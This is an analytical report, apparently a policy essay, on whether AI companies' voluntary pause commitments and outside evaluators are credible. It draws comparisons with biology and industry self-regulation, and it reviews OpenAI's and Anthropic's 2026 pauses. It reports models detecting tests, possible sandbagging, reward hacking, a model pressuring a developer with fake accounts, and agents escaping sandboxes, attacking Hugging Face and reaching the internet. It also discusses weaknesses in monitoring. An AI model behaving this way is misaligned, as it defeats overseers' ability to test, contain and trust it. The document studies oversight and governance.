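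The most serious lapse was that some of Anthropic's tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. These tests could miss a model crossing a threshold, and the promise to act would then never take effect. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, and judged that none of the four lapses had made its models much less safe.

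Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, which outsiders probably could not have compiled, and the lapses were small. But it responded to three of the four by changing the policy. For the other, weak testing methods, it tracked the problem more closely. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules as well as better checks on whether it followed them. Flexibility is sensible in a young field, but a company that can relax a rule after missing it has less reason to meet the next one.

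### Pledges in other fields

AI companies have had only a few years to keep or break their promises. Scientists and other industries have longer records, including two cases in which researchers did stop work. The table compares those two cases with two programmes that companies set up to regulate themselves.

| Pledge | Whom it covered | Who could check | What a breach could cost | How it ended |
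|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Biologists worldwide, by appeal | Colleagues, journals and funders | Reputation, and possibly funding | After about seven months, when a conference agreed on safety rules |
| Bird flu transmission pause, 2012–13 | 39 leading flu researchers | Colleagues, journals and funders | Reputation, and possibly funding | After a year, when the researchers lifted it |
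| Responsible Care, from the late 1980s | Members of the US chemical industry's main trade association | For years, nobody independent | Expulsion, in theory | Still running, now with outside certification |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), from 1979 | Every US nuclear power company | INPO's inspection teams, and a government regulator | Peer pressure, dearer insurance and, from the regulator, fines or closure | Still running |

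### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that the bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The scientists also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the field, to draw up guidelines.

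Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. In 1976 the NIH turned this agreement into rules for the researchers it funded.

The Asilomar case is the best historical evidence that a voluntary pause can work, and it resembles an if-then commitment because the scientists stopped until they had agreed on safeguards. But they were a small group who mostly knew one another, and they depended on public money. They also had little to gain from cheating, because biologists earned credit by publishing their experiments, which would have revealed the breach. An AI company can profit from a model without telling anyone how or when it was trained, and can use it privately to build the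 next one.

Compliance was less reliable when money and competition were involved. In 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, a valuable drug. One team, at the University of California, San Francisco, used carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and the breach became public only later that year. They had broken rules backed by a government funder, so official backing didn't prevent the breach. But this race, among a few laboratories seeking a commercial product, resembles the AI industry much more than the moratorium does.

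The bird flu pause began after two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 virus to spread through the air between ferrets. Many people feared that an accident or a copycat could start a pandemic. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would stop such work for 60 days to give governments and the public time to discuss it.

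The discussion took longer than that, and the researchers kept the pause going for a year. In January 2013, they lifted it for countries that had settled their safety rules. Researchers with US funding had to wait a little longer, until the government had finished its own. The voluntary pause outlasted its original deadline, which is encouraging. It also gave governments time, as Hubinger hoped AI companies' policies would.

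The sacrifice was fairly small, though. Both laboratories had already done their most famous experiments, and they published them during the pause. The pause also needed few others to join, because the leaders of the laboratories whose work had caused the alarm had signed it. An AI pause would interrupt the work from which companies expect most of their future income, and a company that hadn't joined could take their customers. The voluntary pause didn't settle the matter, either. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding a wider range of experiments on flu and two other viruses, and it didn't resume until December 2017.

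### Two industries that policed themselves

The chemical industry started Responsible Care after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The main US trade association made the programme a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. But in the programme's early years, no outsider checked whether they did, and the association didn't expel companies that fell short.

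King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They compared the emissions that US law required each plant to report with those expected for its size and line of business. The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business. After joining, they cleaned up no faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested they were slower. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from a programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

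In later research, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also found that members' plants polluted more than comparable ones, but in a separate study they found that the programme substantially reduced accidents. This may be because an accident damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. If so, companies are more likely to keep safety promises that also protect themselves. An AI company protects itself by preventing the theft of its weights, but it gains much less from halting a model whose dangers would fall mainly on the public.

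Researchers could judge Responsible Care only because a law made chemical plants report their emissions. No comparable figure exists for the danger that AI companies create, which makes a similar failure harder to spot. The comparison is too harsh on AI companies in another respect, because a few frontier developers can watch one another more closely than the chemical association's members could, who numbered well over a hundred and were often obscure.

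The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the most successful of the self-policing schemes. US nuclear power companies founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit and rate each plant about every two years. INPO's leaders report the results to a meeting of the industry's chief executives, which embarrasses the heads of badly run plants in front of their peers. A poor rating can also raise a company's insurance costs.

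Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why the companies accepted this. They believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each had a stake in how well the others behaved. The companies also mostly sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so a company that spent more on safety didn't lose customers to a competitor.

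Even so, peer pressure sometimes needed help from the state. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner had not fixed the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner to change its management, and its top executives left. This case fits well with Askell and colleagues' explanation that INPO succeeded because a regulator with real sanctions stood behind it. But having a regulator did not guarantee that problems would be caught. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid, damage that both INPO and the regulator had missed.

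As with nuclear power, a disaster caused by one AI company could bring harsh regulation on all of them. But the AI industry hasn't yet had an accident like Three Mile Island, and its companies compete directly for the same customers and staff. INPO also asked its members to do something easier than pausing, since a well-run reactor breaks down less and earns more, so improving safety often helped a power company's profits. INPO keeps its detailed findings confidential, which may encourage plant staff to be frank but wouldn't help a foreign government decide whether to trust an American pause.

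### When pledges were kept

People kept these pledges most reliably when an outsider controlled something they needed. Biologists needed grants, and nuclear companies needed licences and insurance. The chemical companies in King and Lenox's study risked nothing comparable by ignoring the codes, and had the worst record of the four groups.

The biologists' pauses were also short and narrow. They covered only particular experiments, so researchers could carry on with other work, and each pause ended once there were rules to replace it. A pause of a few weeks on one AI model would be similar, but neither biology case is evidence that volunteers could sustain a halt to all frontier training for several years.

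Four cases are too few to show which condition mattered most, particularly as several were usually present together. The biologists were few, publicly funded and not yet in business, and any of these might explain why they complied. The cases are also famous, and people tend to remember the pauses that held. Nobody was inspecting the laboratories, so the absence of known breaches in 1974 or 2012 is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems.

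Like the biologists, frontier developers have the advantage of being few, but they mostly lack an outsider with the power of a funder. The suppliers of computing power come closest, because a developer can't train a frontier model without chips and data centres. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power while building their own models, and they make money when their customers keep training. The NIH had no such interest in whether a biologist continued an experiment.

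## Outside inspection: what can be verified

A company's pause happens out of public view, so rivals and governments need an inspector to check it. The inspector would have to establish whether a model has crossed the capability threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough, and whether training has stopped. The first two are scientific judgments, and experts can disagree about them even when they have the same evidence. Whether training has stopped is a matter of fact, but the proof is in the company's own records.

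### Has a model crossed the threshold?

Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for what Karnofsky called a grey zone, and its main example is biological weapons. Anthropic explained in February 2026 that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. These results rule out a strong argument that the risk is low, but they don't provide enough evidence for a strong argument that the risk is high.

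More realistic tests haven't settled the question. Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, an experiment involving practical laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models come out before they finish. If a trial takes six months and the company builds a better model every three months, a reassuring result would apply to a model two generations old, and the current one might still be dangerous. An alarming result would remain useful, since the newer models are presumably at least as capable. Slow trials can therefore justify starting a pause more easily than ending one.

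Anthropic could add its ASL-3 safeguards despite such doubts because they were affordable. It can't expect its rivals to pause on the same grounds.

METR had similar trouble with Anthropic's threshold for AI research, even though Anthropic gave it a private version of the August risk report and extensive other unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated and were no longer much help. A test can't distinguish a capable model from a more capable one once both get nearly everything right.

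Greater access did not remove the ambiguity. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. The public has less evidence to examine because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a reasonable aim, particularly for anyone who wants AI progress to slow down, but it means those developers would have to decide whether to join a pause without being able to examine the evidence for it.

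### When models suspect a test

Tests can also mislead because a model may realise that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which measures whether a model *would* do something harmful.

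A test is a less reliable trigger for a pause if the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves 1 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of runs, then 1,000 runs include only 40 in which it might misbehave. The chance that it behaves well in all 40 is 0.99⁴⁰, or about two in three, so the testers will probably see nothing wrong and the promise to pause won't take effect. They would need about 7,500 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once, compared with 300 if the model never suspected a test.

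That is an extreme case. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, or believe it and behave no differently. But there is some evidence that suspicion affects behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its joint work with OpenAI demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do.

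A good test result can be hard to interpret. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better when AISI recreated the situation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. A company deciding whether to end a pause would need to know which, since only better training would make the model safer in use.

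A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also give a company an excuse to ignore a bad result. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. A developer could therefore dismiss the attack as something the model did only because it thought nobody would get hurt. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. For a commitment to pause, this would mean giving more weight to an alarming result than to a reassuring one.

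Tests of what a model *could* do are less vulnerable, but a model that recognised a test might deliberately do badly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The limitations it lists for that argument include that the models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

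### Are the safeguards adequate?

The most detailed public evidence on safeguards comes from METR's examination of the same risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions.

Anthropic gives several arguments for that claim. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice. It bases this on its experience with earlier models, its experiments in deliberately training misaligned ones, and its tests of the current ones. Another is that monitoring, restricted computing environments and reviews of code changes would probably stop much of the harm that less severe misalignment might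 cause. If the severe kind did exist, Anthropic claims only that its measures would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its low estimate of the risk therefore depends heavily on being right that its models don't have this problem.

METR based its review only on the internal version of the report and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback.

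METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. But METR thought this was mainly due to the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the assessment would have come out differently if the risk had been higher. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

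This matters for if-then commitments because by the time one takes effect, a developer can no longer argue that the model is too limited to cause a catastrophe. METR's agreement with Anthropic about the July models therefore gives little reason to expect that the safeguards would be adequate at the next threshold. Monitoring may also become less effective as models improve. AISI wrote in December that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems were weakening.

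A company may not know how well its own safeguards are working. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in the August report an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that it hadn't noticed earlier. Anyone who took the company's word about these classifiers would have relied on incomplete protection, even though Anthropic had not lied.

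Preparing for an inspection can itself expose such mistakes. In July 2026, after an automated search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company discovered the missing set while collecting material to share with METR, before METR had read any of those transcripts. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

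In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra doubts that inspectors can verify much about safeguards yet. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but she wrote this in a personal capacity. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to seize control. She would rather have outsiders investigate the risk and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other companies could copy practices that work and independent scientists could judge the quality of an evaluator's work.

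That last point affects whether a pause is credible, because if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, rivals have to trust the evaluator's judgment instead of the company's. About six weeks after Cotra made this argument, METR published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic without most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

### Embedded evaluators

Most outside testers used to receive a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a dangerous model could do harm while only the company was using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, which nobody can learn by testing only the model.

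In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei called this the key step in making it possible to verify commitments to slow down. He compared it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank.

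Amodei also wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training". In his plan, evaluators would confirm that a company had taken enough time to make its models safe. Confirming that it had stopped training would be a different task, though the same access would help.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already taken part in METR's one-month pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside them, reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). After Amodei's essay, Anthropic and OpenAI started to bring evaluators in for longer.

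On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced an agreement with the consulting company Accenture. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with another evaluator, SecureBio, and was in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same level of access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, and two groups that study how AI models work, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares four of these arrangements.

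| Company and evaluator | Access | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six people on site, with company equipment and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Its conclusions, without a veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Anthropic, Accenture | Evaluation of models, alignment and safeguards, with many details still undecided | No agreed reporting standard yet |
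| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with limited access covering training, testing and internal use | Public reports, including an account of the limits on its work |
| OpenAI, Transluce | On-site staff for six weeks, reviewing alignment tests done after a model's main training | Its independent findings about those tests |

METR now has a stronger right to publish its findings on Anthropic. Anthropic could have blocked the October review of its safeguards. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under the new terms. It can still demand redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but METR can disclose that Anthropic has used this power and whether any of METR's conclusions depended significantly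 on the removed material. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review but removed most of the key evidence from the later assessment, probably because METR saw far more confidential material the second time.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and useful investigations but concludes that it has not met Altman's commitment. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

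### Could embedded evaluators verify a pause without a state?

The companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic has set conditions for evaluators' independence, for example that they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that wants its contract renewed has a reason to avoid embarrassing the client. Anthropic's competitors, which could hire the same firm, may doubt a favourable report for that reason.

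The companies can also send their evaluators away. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it checks. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the legal standard of independence for accountants.

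Gyges is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic. It can't order the company to stop training, and it has to leave if Anthropic wants it to. But the conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check seems too strong, because METR has found and published things that Anthropic would presumably have preferred not to see published. Anthropic would also draw suspicion if it dismissed METR, since rivals would wonder what it wanted to hide. OpenAI would face less suspicion when its pilots with Apollo and Transluce end, because people already expect them to last only a few weeks or months.

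Even a trusted evaluator might not see every training run. An evaluator with an employee's access could fairly easily confirm that a particular run has stopped, by looking at the records of the computers involved and talking to the engineers. Confirming that the company isn't training something else is much harder, because the evaluator would need a list of the computers the company owns or rents and some way to know that the list was complete. A state could compare the list with the records of chip makers and data centres, using the kind of monitoring that MIRI's researchers propose, but an evaluator would usually have to rely on the company.

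An employee's access may not be enough to verify a pause, since ordinary employees don't see everything. Anthropic, for example, guarantees only 200 employees access to its unredacted risk reports. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can observe models during training, which would help. Transluce's role at OpenAI is limited to later alignment tests, so it would be poorly placed to notice a second training run. A company can also overlook its own activities, as Anthropic did when its first search missed some of the tests that had internet access.

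An evaluator that confirmed a halt would still have to convince outsiders. The best evidence would be information about computing power and training, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive. But the evaluator could withhold the details and report only whether training had stopped. METR was able to share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, even when it had to leave out the evidence. A rival that trusted METR's honesty could accept a report that training had stopped without trusting the evaluator's judgment on a difficult scientific question, so in that respect an evaluator could vouch for a halt more easily than for a company's safeguards.

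METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it the closest thing yet to the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed. If both companies promised to pause and opened all their computing records to METR, each could learn from METR whether the other had stopped. METR could publicize a breach, but it couldn't fine the company, shut down its computers, or inspect a third developer that refused to let it in.

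Amodei had already committed Anthropic voluntarily to embedded evaluators when, by November, he was proposing them and outside audits as principles for legislation. His comparison with banking fits a legal requirement much better than a voluntary commitment, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors when it dislikes what they find.

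## Observed pauses: what companies did in 2026

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, and OpenAI was about to rewrite its own. Both companies then halted some work anyway, without a government order. These pauses are the most direct evidence so far of what frontier developers do when they doubt they can control a model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI was testing several models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw, escaped, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. In his September essay, Amodei described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood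 Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in, thought the agents were seeking a high score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme.

Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. But Amodei worried that in six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

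OpenAI and Anthropic later announced three halts that bear on whether companies will stop without an order:

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks | A model in training reached the internet | No incident, according to Amodei |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Pre-training of the next model |
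| What the halt left out | Smaller training runs, and Astra work that met stricter security rules | Less capable models | Other training and research |
| Length | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run | Eleven days at most | At least six weeks |
| When the public learned of it | 18 August, after the two weeks | 25 September, during the pause | 30 November, during the delay |
| Did a threshold written in advance require it? | Only the restrictions on Astra | No | No |

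### OpenAI's pause in August

After the incident, OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a safer way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run indefinitely and used smaller runs to gather evidence that its safeguards worked.

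On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that had no part in the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required.

The restrictions on Astra are the one clear case in 2026 of a threshold written in advance slowing a company's work. OpenAI also acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, which is the right approach when the evidence is unclear. But the threshold doesn't explain the two-week pause, which covered other models too. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face incident and rapid progress in its research as further reasons. Axios reported that OpenAI insisted its new measures were part of a broader tightening,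 not just a reaction to the breach.

OpenAI used some of the time to build monitoring that could trigger a pause in a run. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers. In *Will Anthropic slow down?*, Heath (2026) called this a substantial "compute tax" and thought the market would probably have reacted strongly if OpenAI had already been a public company.

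The investigators rely partly on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Fortune (2026) pointed to research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this reasoning doesn't always reveal a model's real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. If that training doesn't work as designed, the written reasoning could give OpenAI false confidence that it is safe to resume.

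### Anthropic's pauses before November

On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its risk report. Four days later, OpenAI announced a pause, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging.

The companies' actions differed less than their statements. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that over the previous month it had paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models. For several weeks it had also paused training on the riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks for models. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor.

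Anthropic had probably already begun this pause when it said that it didn't need one. The pause and that statement may be consistent, because suspending some environments is a smaller step than suspending a model. But a rival that relied on Anthropic's statements in mid-August would have concluded that only OpenAI was holding back.

Anthropic had also interrupted its work twice before the summer's incidents. In February it noticed that a model was learning to fool its training process, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. In April it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them.

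No public scandal forced either step. Both look much like ordinary quality control, since a model that learns to cheat in training is both a worse product and more dangerous. The April freeze stopped changes to the environments, which is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping training.

### The endorsements of 12 September

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He wanted this because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents could do. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about alignment from the weak models of the time. He believed they could learn much from current models, and so would now have a use for the extra time.

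Within nine hours, the leaders of three rival companies had agreed with Dario Amodei (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Hassabis said the essay pointed in the right direction but its details needed working through.

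Musk and Hassabis agreed with Anthropic's essay, but their replies, as Berkowitz quotes them, contained no date, limit or condition, so nobody could later show that either company had broken its word. Altman offered more. He promised outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic had, and in an interview released that day he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because it had too much safety work to do. After the essay, Anthropic brought in embedded evaluators in October and delayed training in November. OpenAI paused training again within two weeks, but only after a model had escaped its restrictions.

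David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were either an election-season trick or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies that helped write them. Anthropic's later delay is fairly good evidence against the election charge, because the company announced it almost four weeks after the midterms. It is weaker evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, because Amodei announced the delay in the same essay that proposed new legislation.

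### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September, OpenAI was training a research model on a task that involved searching the web. The model was supposed to have access only to an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to consult a public chatbot on the live internet.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the automatic shutdown then failed, and OpenAI needed two and a half more hours to stop the run by hand. Even with the alert acknowledged, OpenAI was slow to halt a single run on computers it controlled.

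After stopping that run, OpenAI decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to a company statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences to look for other gaps. OpenAI also abandoned the model involved and planned a new run with better alignment training.

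The length of this pause is unclear. OpenAI later said it ran from 20 September to 1 October, or eleven days. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents involving federal websites. If so, OpenAI stopped one run on the 20th and the rest about five days later, and the wider pause lasted about six days.

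Rivals had even less information about when the pause ended. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported OpenAI's announcement on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. By OpenAI's own dates, the pause had ended three weeks earlier. A competitor that had paused in response to OpenAI and waited for news of its restart would have needlessly lost three weeks of training.

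The escape also casts doubt on how OpenAI had ended its August pause. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. OpenAI had decided for itself when those upgrades were good enough to resume training, and a model got past them about a month later. The upgrades were of some use, because the monitoring caught the escape quickly. But an outside assessor would have had good reason to ask for more testing before training resumed.

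### OpenAI's halt system

In November, OpenAI described a new system for halting its work. A central control can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Frontier training no longer has access to the live internet, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

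The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. In September most of the delay came earlier, between the alert and the decision to stop the run by hand. If the automatic stop failed again and nobody acted for two hours, the new control would speed up only the final step. It should help most when a person has already decided to halt many jobs at once.

This is a small, private version of part of MIRI's off switch. OpenAI could use it to stop its own training quickly, and a government with authority over OpenAI could order it to do so. Without such an order, OpenAI alone decides when to use it, and OpenAI has no equivalent for its competitors' computers.

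### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by January.

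*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. He said the delay had allowed Anthropic to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

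Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using that model in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental, and Amodei presents it as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He had recommended 60 to 90 days.

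If a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait leaves each model 76 days, or 84 percent of the time, to help develop its successor. A 60-day wait leaves a third of the time, and a 90-day wait leaves none. Even then, the company could keep using the previous model for research, so it would lose only the new model's advantage over the old one.

Anthropic's wait is more like an if-then commitment than any of the pauses are, because Anthropic has stated its trigger and length in advance. It doesn't depend on a disputed judgment about danger or on what competitors do. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and can change the number of days, which Amodei says may rise over time.

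### What outsiders could know

Almost everything known about these pauses comes from the companies that made them. In August a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay Astra's release. This is evidence that OpenAI had made the plan, but the official did not say that anyone had checked whether training had stopped. The outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident were studying what the agents had done, not auditing a pause.

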